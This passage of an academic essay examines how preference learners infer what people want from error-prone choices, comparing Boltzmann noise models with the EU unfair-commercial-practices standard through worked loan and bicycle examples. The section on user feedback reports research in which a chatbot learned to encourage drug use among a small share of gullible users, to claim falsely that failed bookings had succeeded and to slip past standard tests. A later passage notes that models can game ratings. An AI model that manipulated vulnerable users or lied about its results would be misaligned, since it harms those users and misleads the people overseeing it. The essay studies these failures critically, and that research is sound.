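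If the aim is only to find the best course of action, the Boltzmann model tolerates much more error. It works as long as the person is more likely to take the best action than any other in every situation. Random carelessness meets this condition, even if it does not follow the model's exact formula. The Linda problem violates it, as does any sales technique that leads most customers to take the worse offer. The model that assumes perfect choice tolerates no error. None of the standard models can guarantee the right answer if the learner is wrong about how much the person cares about the future.

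These standards are strict because Skalse and Abate count a learned reward function as either equivalent to the true one or not. But a learner that is slightly wrong about a person's patience may be only slightly wrong about her preferences. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) asked whether small errors in the model of behaviour lead to small errors in the inferred reward.

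In the worst case, a preference learner can get a person's reward badly wrong even though its model of human behaviour predicts almost exactly what that person does. Such a person is possible for any set of observed actions, if actions can vary continuously. The case is contrived, however, because the person has to depart from the model at precisely the actions that the learner observes.

The expected error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model of behaviour if a further condition holds. Roughly, making an option more valuable must never make the person less inclined to choose it. If Greta already prefers chocolate to vanilla, improving the chocolate must not push her towards vanilla. Most of the biases that Hong and colleagues simulated fitted this pattern, though they found a simple navigation problem that violates the condition.

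They then recorded ten people playing a game in which the player lands a spacecraft on a pad, and the learner had to infer where the pad was. The players misjudged gravity and often crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. A learner that assumed they were skilled pilots could easily infer that they were aiming for the crash site. As the researchers made the learner's model more like the real players, its estimate of the pad's position steadily improved. This is encouraging, but the researchers could check the estimate because they knew where every player wanted to land.

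*Human irrationality* (2021) gives less support for using the Boltzmann model by default. In its simulations, wrongly assuming Boltzmann errors harmed the inference of preferences far more than the irrationality itself did. One simulated traveller looks at most four steps ahead, so she heads for a small reward nearby without seeing a larger one further off. A Boltzmann learner assumes that she has seen both and infers that the distant reward cannot be much better. A learner that accounts for how far she can see avoids this mistake.

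### When the system can influence the errors

All these models treat human error as existing before the system starts learning. But a chatbot that learns from its users' ratings can also cause errors in those ratings, because its answers affect how users feel when they rate it.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, using language models to simulate users. They took a chatbot that its developers had already trained to be safe and repeatedly retrained it on the simulated users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In one scenario, users told the chatbot about a harmful temptation, such as drug use, and rated it well if it encouraged them. In another, the chatbot's booking tool failed, but users could not see the failure and disliked being told about it. Within a few rounds, the chatbot learned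 to encourage the drug use and to claim that the booking had succeeded.

Realistically, not everyone would reward a chatbot for encouraging them to take drugs, so Williams and colleagues made only some of the users manipulable. The background information described these users as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent. Even when only 2% of users were manipulable, the chatbot learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful behaviour, while giving everybody else appropriate advice. It did so even without being told outright that a user was gullible.

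The training method learns from single ratings rather than Bradley–Terry comparisons, but it also assumes that a good rating means the same from everyone. Under that assumption, treating the 2% differently is the best strategy, since each group then gives the highest ratings it can. This different treatment is also hard to notice. The chatbot's scores on standard tests for flattery and toxic language did not change, because the tests lacked the cues that set off the harmful behaviour.

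Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Adding safety data to the training mix improved the chatbot's test scores but otherwise did little, even when it made up three-quarters of the total. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some scenarios. In the booking scenario, the chatbot stopped lying but learned to talk users out of their trips instead, for instance by asking whether they wanted to go to New York in this weather.

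Simulated users cannot show how many real people would reward such behaviour, but the experiments do show that the number need not be large. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a model trained on real users' reactions and tested on live traffic. Positive feedback rose significantly, but the training also caused unwelcome changes in the model's behaviour and gave it opportunities to game the ratings. The paper suggests adding constraints to prevent this and extending the method to longer-term measures, such as whether users keep coming back. The constraints may help, but the longer-term measures could make things worse for some people, since a user who has become dependent on a chatbot is very likely to return.

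## The legal standard compared with noise models

The 2005 Directive identifies conditions that make choices unreliable but gives no probabilities. The Boltzmann model assigns a probability to every possible choice but does not specify what in the setting makes mistakes more likely. An engineer could use the law to find doubtful choices and the formula to work out what those choices still reveal about preferences. This works in some cases, but the two models define mistakes differently.

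### Two accounts of error

| | The 2005 Directive | The Boltzmann model |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as error | A decision that a trader's practice distorts | Choosing the option that is worth less to the person |
| What triggers it | False or missing information, misleading presentation, pressure | Nothing in the setting, though slips are likelier when options are close in value |
| Direction | Usually towards what the trader wants | No particular direction |
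| Size | "Appreciable", with no scale | Set by β and the gap in value |
| Whom it affects | The average consumer, or the average member of a target group or vulnerable group | Everyone alike, unless designers fit β to each person |
| How the model changes | Through judgments and legislation | Through new data or a designer's decision |

The legal and Boltzmann accounts of error disagree about Ben and Clara, two of the imaginary buyers of an electric bicycle. In the Boltzmann model, Ben made a mistake by buying a bicycle he could not carry up to his flat, because his €3,000 was worth more to him than the bicycle, but a court would leave his choice alone. A false claim led Clara to buy a bicycle that she loved. If it suited her better than the rival's, she made no mistake in the Boltzmann model, but her choice was still impaired in the legal sense.

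The economist Bernheim would defer to a person's choice unless she misunderstands what the options lead to. In his example, Norma likes bananas more than apples and apples more than pears. She picks a yellow box over a red box of apples because she remembers seeing bananas in the yellow one, but it contains pears. Her choice is a mistake because her belief about the box is wrong, even though nothing is wrong with her taste in fruit. By this definition, Ben and Clara both made mistakes, even though the dealer caused only Clara's misunderstanding.

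Bernheim's definition suits a preference learner better than the legal definition does, because a choice based on a false belief is misleading about preferences no matter who caused the belief. But an observer has to find out what Norma remembered, whereas a court can start from the trader's advertisement. Starting from the advertisement also avoids the circular reasoning that Bernheim finds in common definitions of mistakes, where economists identify mistakes as choices that conflict with "true preferences" and infer true preferences from choices that are not mistakes.

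The Directive does not specify the direction of a distortion, but it can usually be inferred from the trader's interest in making sales. The size is harder to infer. Suppose that the typical reaction is whatever most customers do. A practice that raises sales from 45% to 55% of customers then changes the typical reaction, while one that raises them from 10% to 40% does not, although it sways three times as many people. In the Boltzmann model with β set to 1, the two practices add 0.40 and 1.79, respectively, to the apparent value of the product. Courts need not read "typical" so literally, but a finding of distortion alone would not tell an engineer which correction to make.

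Emiliou cites Advocate General Medina's description of the average consumer as a legal fiction that reduces very varied situations to "a common denominator". A noise model that uses a single β for everyone simplifies people in much the same way. With enough choices from each person, however, designers can fit a separate β to everyone, whereas a court can hardly examine every customer and at most considers the average member of a group.

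The legal standard also changes more slowly than noise models do. Engineers can refit β whenever they observe new choices, though a better fit does not show that they have separated wants from errors correctly. The Court of Justice ruled on the sales in *Compass Banca* more than six years after they had ended. The Digital Fairness Act proposal followed a 2024 review. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, the review found the main consumer directives still fit for purpose in principle but becoming less effective against manipulative and addictive design, influencer marketing and personalisation. The proposal adds nearly twenty fairly specific obligations. In effect, the Commission wants to name more triggers while keeping the same general picture of the average buyer.

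Hinrichs and De Hert cite the legal philosopher Gustav Radbruch, who held that lawmakers have to keep adjusting the imagined person behind the law to keep it in touch with social reality. Engineers also have to keep adjusting a noise model, but they can do it without telling anyone, while courts and legislatures have to publish their changes and usually their reasons.

### The loan example in numbers

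Suppose a bank offers the same optional insurance to two groups of 1,000 borrowers, assigned at random so that the groups have similar preferences. In the first group, borrowers who want the insurance sign for it together with the loan, and 700 do so. In the second, they sign for it a week after the loan, and 300 do so. The numbers are invented, but the arrangements resemble those in *Compass Banca*.

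With β set to 1, the Boltzmann formula gives the value of taking the insurance, compared with going without it, as

value gap = ln(p / (1 − p))

where p is the share of borrowers who take it and ln is the natural logarithm, which reverses exp. For borrowers who sign together, the gap is ln(0.7 / 0.3), or +0.85. For those who sign a week apart, it is ln(0.3 / 0.7), or −0.85. The insurance thus appears to be worth having in one group and not worth having in the other.

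A learner that ignores the setting would pool the 2,000 choices. Half the borrowers took the insurance, so it would estimate a gap of 0, meaning that people are indifferent. This estimate depends on how many borrowers the bank put in each group. If 1,800 had signed together and 200 a week apart, 1,320 would have taken the insurance and the estimated gap would be +0.66. The bank could therefore make its insurance look more valuable by using the joint signing more often.

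Adjusting β does not solve the problem. If the insurance is really worth −0.85, no positive β can raise the predicted uptake to 50%. To reach 70%, β would have to be −1, but designers require it to be positive. The learner needs a separate term for the influence of the setting:

P(takes the insurance) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(V + F)))

V is the value of the insurance to the borrower, and F is the push that a way of signing gives towards taking it. The data require V + F to be +0.85 when people sign together and −0.85 when they sign a week apart. Since each way of signing has its own F, there are two equations and three unknowns. These are three of the possible solutions:

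| Which signing is undistorted | Value of the insurance (V) | Push from signing together | Push from signing a week apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| A week apart | −0.85 | +1.69 | 0 |
| Together | +0.85 | 0 | −1.69 |
| Neither | 0 | +0.85 | −0.85 |

If the separate signing is undistorted, most borrowers do not want the insurance and the joint signing has a framing effect of 1.69. If the joint signing is undistorted, most borrowers want the insurance, but the week's delay makes many of them forget to buy it or put it off. If both signings distort the choice equally but in opposite directions, borrowers are indifferent on average. Every row reproduces the 70% and the 30% exactly, so data on a million more borrowers would make those percentages more precise but would not show which row is correct.

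To choose a row, the learner needs a premise about the conditions in which people choose well. An engineer might reasonably prefer the separate signing because a decision after a week's reflection deserves more trust, but this is a normative judgement that does not follow from the 2,000 choices.

Asking the borrowers what they believed would help. If 400 of the 700 said they had thought the bank required the insurance, the learner could disregard their choices under Bernheim's definition. Doing so would still rely on the premise that choices made under a false belief count for less, but few people would dispute that. A borrower who knew the insurance was optional, and took it because €12 looked small next to €160, is a harder case because she had no false belief.

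### How far weaker assumptions go

A learner can draw some conclusions without deciding which setting is undistorted. Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, assume that people who would choose the same option in both settings really want it. They also assume that the setting pushes everyone it affects in the same direction. If so, in the loan example, the 30% who take the insurance a week later would also take it at once, and the 30% who refuse it at once would also refuse it later. The other 40% would take it at once but refuse it later.

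Half of the borrowers with a settled choice therefore want the insurance. The share among all borrowers lies between 30% and 70%, depending on what the 40% who follow the setting want. It is risky to assume that they resemble the other borrowers. In Goldin and Reck's data on an employer's pension plan, employees who were more easily swayed by whether enrolment was the default also tended to be keener on the pension. The borrowers who follow the setting might likewise need the insurance more than the others, for instance because their lives are less orderly.

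If some borrowers react in the opposite direction, we may learn even less from their choices. Suppose 70% buy the insurance only when they sign at once, while the other 30% refuse anything offered in a hurry but come back to buy it a week later. The purchase rates are again 70% and 30%, but every borrower's choice depends on the timing, so any share of them, from none to all, could want the insurance.

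An analyst who wants a single figure can add what economists call a refinement, such as the assumption that everyone chooses what they most want in one of the settings. Goldin and Reck think there is often little reason to believe this when choices depend on defaults or the order of the options. A legal standard might provide a reason by identifying one setting as fair.

In the loan example, the law probably cannot determine which choices a learner should trust. Under *Compass Banca*, an authority that has found the practice unfair may order an interval to stop it, but the order is not a finding that people choose what they want after a week. A right to cancel might be an equally lawful remedy. If 55% of borrowers kept the insurance with a right to cancel, a learner that trusted those choices would infer a value of +0.20, whereas one that trusted choices made after the interval would infer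 −0.85. Both would be following the law, but they would disagree about whether most borrowers want the insurance.

### A group that the average hides

The vulnerable-group rule in Article 5(3) deals with a different problem. Suppose 30% of borrowers take the insurance after reading a plain leaflet. The bank then tries a sales pitch about illness and debt, which has no effect on 95% of borrowers but raises uptake from 30% to 90% among the other 5%, who have recently been seriously ill. Overall uptake rises to 33% (0.95 × 30% + 0.05 × 90%).

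In the Boltzmann model with β set to 1, the apparent value of the insurance rises by only 0.14 for borrowers as a whole, but by 3.04 for those who have been ill. Fitting one value to everyone would therefore suggest that the pitch makes little difference, even though among 10,000 borrowers it leads to 300 sales that the leaflet would not have produced, all to the 500 who have been ill.

The bank's own tests might miss this. If it showed the leaflet to 1,000 borrowers and the pitch to another 1,000, a difference of three percentage points could easily be chance. If it compared only the 50 or so people in each group who had been ill, the jump from 30% to 90% would be obvious, but the bank has to know which people to compare. If it observes only one decision from each borrower and knows nothing else about them, no statistical method can distinguish a strong effect on a few people from a weak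 effect on many.

The legal standard has an advantage here because Article 5(3) lets a court consider the vulnerable group separately, whether it is 5% of customers or half of them. A preference learner could copy this by estimating the effect of each sales practice separately for people who are old, ill or in other circumstances that the law recognises. Separate estimates matter even for small groups, because a chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained on simulated users' ratings learned to single out the 2% who were manipulable.

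The legal categories may miss some groups, however, such as people who are lonely or have slept badly. An engineer could search beyond the legal list for any characteristic that predicts a large effect. But a search through hundreds of characteristics will find some large effects by chance, so the engineer would have to confirm them on new borrowers.

Identifying the group also does not show that all its purchases were mistakes. Of the 450 people in it who buy after the pitch, about 150 would have bought after reading the leaflet. If a learner has reason to trust the choices similar people made after reading the leaflet, it would do better to rely on those than to discard all 450 purchases.

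### Law as a source of targets for AI

Several researchers have proposed using law to specify what AI systems should aim at. Nay (2022), in *Law Informs Code*, starts from the problem that nobody can specify in advance what an AI system should do in every situation. Legislators and contract drafters have the same problem, and they deal with it by using standards, such as a duty to act in someone's best interests, that people can apply to unforeseen situations. Nay proposes treating public law as a store of democratically endorsed judgements about which actions are acceptable in which circumstances, and having AI systems learn from it.

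*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) surveys the field that has since grown up around this idea. It distinguishes between using the content of legal rules as a target, using legal methods of interpretation to guide an AI system's reasoning, and borrowing legal structures such as the duties of an agent. For example, an AI system that follows the content of fraud law would make no fraudulent claims when marketing a product, whether or not that law applies to AI systems.

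A shop's AI system that followed consumer law in this way would also collect better data, because customers' choices would better reflect what they wanted if the system did not mislead or pressure them. This benefit is indirect and limited to avoiding distortions that the system itself would have caused.

These proposals mainly concern how an AI system should act. Using the law to interpret people's choices needs its own argument. A preference learner cannot separate what people want from their errors by observing choices alone, so it needs a further assumption. The 2005 Directive could supply that assumption if the law identifies conditions in which choices are unreliable, reflects a judgement that society shares rather than just an engineer's opinion, and is precise enough for a computer system to use.

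### Whether choices need a supplement

The claim that a consumer's preferences cannot be inferred from choices alone is the best-supported part of the argument. Armstrong and Mindermann proved a general version of it, and the loan example is a simple case.

Economists have nevertheless found ways to learn from imperfect choices without relying on the law. *Price-Based Attention and Welfare* (2025) shows that, for one form of bounded rationality, ordinary choice data are enough to work out what makes people better off. This does not refute the claim, because the analyst has to assume that people are boundedly rational in that way. Goldin and Reck warn that the conclusions often depend on which model of behaviour the analyst picks, and that choice data may not show which model is right.

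The learner could also leave some options unranked. In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) propose, roughly, that one option is better for a person than another only if she never chooses the other when both are available. Under this rule, a borrower who takes the insurance in one setting and refuses it in the other has revealed no ranking, so the learner should not infer one. In later work, Bernheim applies the rule only to choices that merit deference. If the price someone puts on an object varies between $3 and $5 across such choices, Bernheim accepts that it is worth between $3 and $5 to her.

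This kind of caution suits a system that can wait or ask again better than one that has to decide today whether to recommend the insurance. Somebody still has to determine which choices merit deference. The law could guide that decision, but so could psychological experiments, interviews with borrowers or an engineer's own stated assumptions. The case for using the law therefore depends on showing that it does this well.

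### Whether the law identifies unreliable choices

The Directive regulates traders, which limits what a learner can conclude from it about buyers' choices. If a court finds that a practice materially distorts decisions, the learner has good reason to distrust purchases made under that practice. A finding of no breach is a much weaker reason to trust purchases, because the trader may have met the standard of diligence, or the buyers may have made their mistakes on their own, as Ben did. A careful designer would therefore use the law only to lower the learner's confidence in some choices.

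Findings against traders also vary in value. A designer would have to look for findings about the effect on consumers' decisions and treat others, such as those based on the Annex I list, as weaker warnings. Most sales never come before a court, so the system would usually have to predict what a court would find, which adds another source of error.

The law also covers little outside markets. Preference learners use data on which film a person watches, which route she drives and which of two chatbot answers she prefers. Often no trader is trying to sell her anything, and she is making no transactional decision. Kolt and colleagues acknowledge that law does not address many important questions and covers only a small part of a community's values, so they regard compliance with it as a minimum for safe AI.

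Designers could extend the standard by analogy, much as Kolt and colleagues would apply some legal rules to AI systems as if they were people. The analogy works well when a chatbot falsely tells a user that it has booked her flight and she gives it a high rating. Her rating is based on a false statement, so the learner should discount it, just as it would discount Clara's purchase as evidence that she preferred the bicycle to the rival's model. Flattery fits the analogy poorly. The Directive lets traders make products appealing through branding, so a designer who followed it closely might accept ratings inflated by flattery. Chatbot engineers regard flattery as a serious problem and would need a stricter standard than the Directive's.

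Such an extension may be sensible, but it is the designer's decision, not the legislature's. The further designers apply the standard from shopping, the less they can rely on the law's authority to justify using it.

### Whose judgement the law expresses

Armstrong and Mindermann think people rely on shared assumptions to understand one another. A law that a parliament has debated and courts have applied for two decades seems a good place to look for those assumptions. Nay argues that the alternatives to law, such as surveys, people hired to label ethical situations and the beliefs of AI developers, have no authoritative way of combining different views. Kolt and colleagues say that many leading reward models are not open to the public. By contrast, anyone can read the 2005 Directive and campaign to change it.

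The average consumer originated in disputes over imports, which makes it an awkward model of consumer rationality. The European Parliament and the Council later adopted it in the 2005 Directive, which is a fair answer to the complaint that it rests on judges' authority alone, but they were agreeing on how to share the burden of care between buyers and sellers. People may well agree that Mars should be free to use its wrapper, and also that a customer who misread it did not get what she thought she was buying. The law records only the first judgement, so it does not supply the one a preference learner needs.

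Nay concedes that law partly reflects the history of political power and is not a perfect summary of what citizens want, but he still considers it the most legitimate source available. He may be right about broad questions, such as whether an AI system should deceive people. His view is less convincing on the narrow question of when a purchase reveals a preference, where a well-designed consumer survey could be more informative than a directive about trade practices.

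National courts may also reach different judgements, as Hinrichs and De Hert expect. Suppose an Italian court finds the joint signing of a loan and insurance misleading while a Dutch court accepts it, and that in both countries 70% of borrowers take the insurance when they sign for it with the loan and 30% when they sign a week later. A learner that relied on choices made at joint signings wherever these were lawful would infer that the insurance has a value of +0.85 to Dutch borrowers. For Italian borrowers, it would use the choices made at separate signings and infer −0.85.

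There could be a good reason for such a difference. Dutch borrowers might know that insurance is optional, and courts are supposed to take social and cultural factors into account. But if the judges merely disagreed about how much care to expect of a borrower, the difference would not be evidence of what Italians and Dutch people want. Replacing the Directive with a regulation would give every country the same text, but judges could still assess borrowers differently.

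A designer also has to choose which country's law to apply. Kolt and colleagues list several possibilities, including where the system operates, where its servers are, and where its developer or user is. The user's location seems the most natural choice for interpreting her decisions, since the aim is to understand her. An American company that used the EU benchmark everywhere would impose a European compromise on people who had no part in it.

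### Whether the standard is precise enough

Legal terms such as "reasonably observant" and "appreciably impair" do not translate into numbers, and Schebesta and Purnhagen found no clear pattern in how the Court applies the average-consumer test. In response to the general complaint that legal language is vague, Kolt and colleagues argue that every instruction in ordinary language is open to interpretation, including the principles that AI companies write for their own systems. Lawyers at least have established methods for resolving doubts, such as following earlier decisions. This is a good reply for a system that has to decide whether an action is lawful, but a preference learner also needs to know how far a practice shifts choices, which cannot be measured by more legal reasoning.

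An experiment can measure how much a misleading claim changes a product's apparent value, if the law identifies both the problem and a suitable comparison. Suppose a dealer advertises an electric bicycle with a false range of 100 km, and 40% of visitors buy it. When a researcher shows similar visitors the same advertisement with the true range of 60 km, 25% buy it. With β set to 1, the implied values are −0.41 and −1.10, so the false figure adds 0.69 to the bicycle's apparent value. The learner can subtract that amount from the value it infers from other sales to similar customers who saw the same claim.

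This works better than in the loan example because hardly anyone would dispute that the fair comparison is the same offer with correct and complete information. When two accurate presentations lead to different choices, as with the joint and separate signings, the law may condemn one presentation without establishing that choices made under the other show what people want. The legal standard therefore helps a preference learner most with lies and omissions, and least with framing.

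When it is unclear whether a practice is distorting, the learner could use a probability instead of a verdict. If it assigned a 60% probability to the separate signing being the undistorted one and 40% to the joint signing, its average estimate of the insurance's value would be −0.17. This reflects the uncertainty better than a verdict would, but courts do not publish such probabilities, so the designer would have to estimate them from the few past judgments or guess.

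A precise list of triggers would create its own problem because, as Kolt and colleagues warn, AI systems might obey the letter of a rule while defeating its purpose. Suppose a learner gives less weight to insurance sales when borrowers sign both contracts at the same moment, and another part of the bank's software tries to maximise the sales that get full weight. That software might start leaving ten minutes between the signatures, even though borrowers would still be sitting at the same desk and feel just as hurried. A judge could see that the gap made no difference, but a learner that checked only whether the signing times differed would count those sales as free choices.
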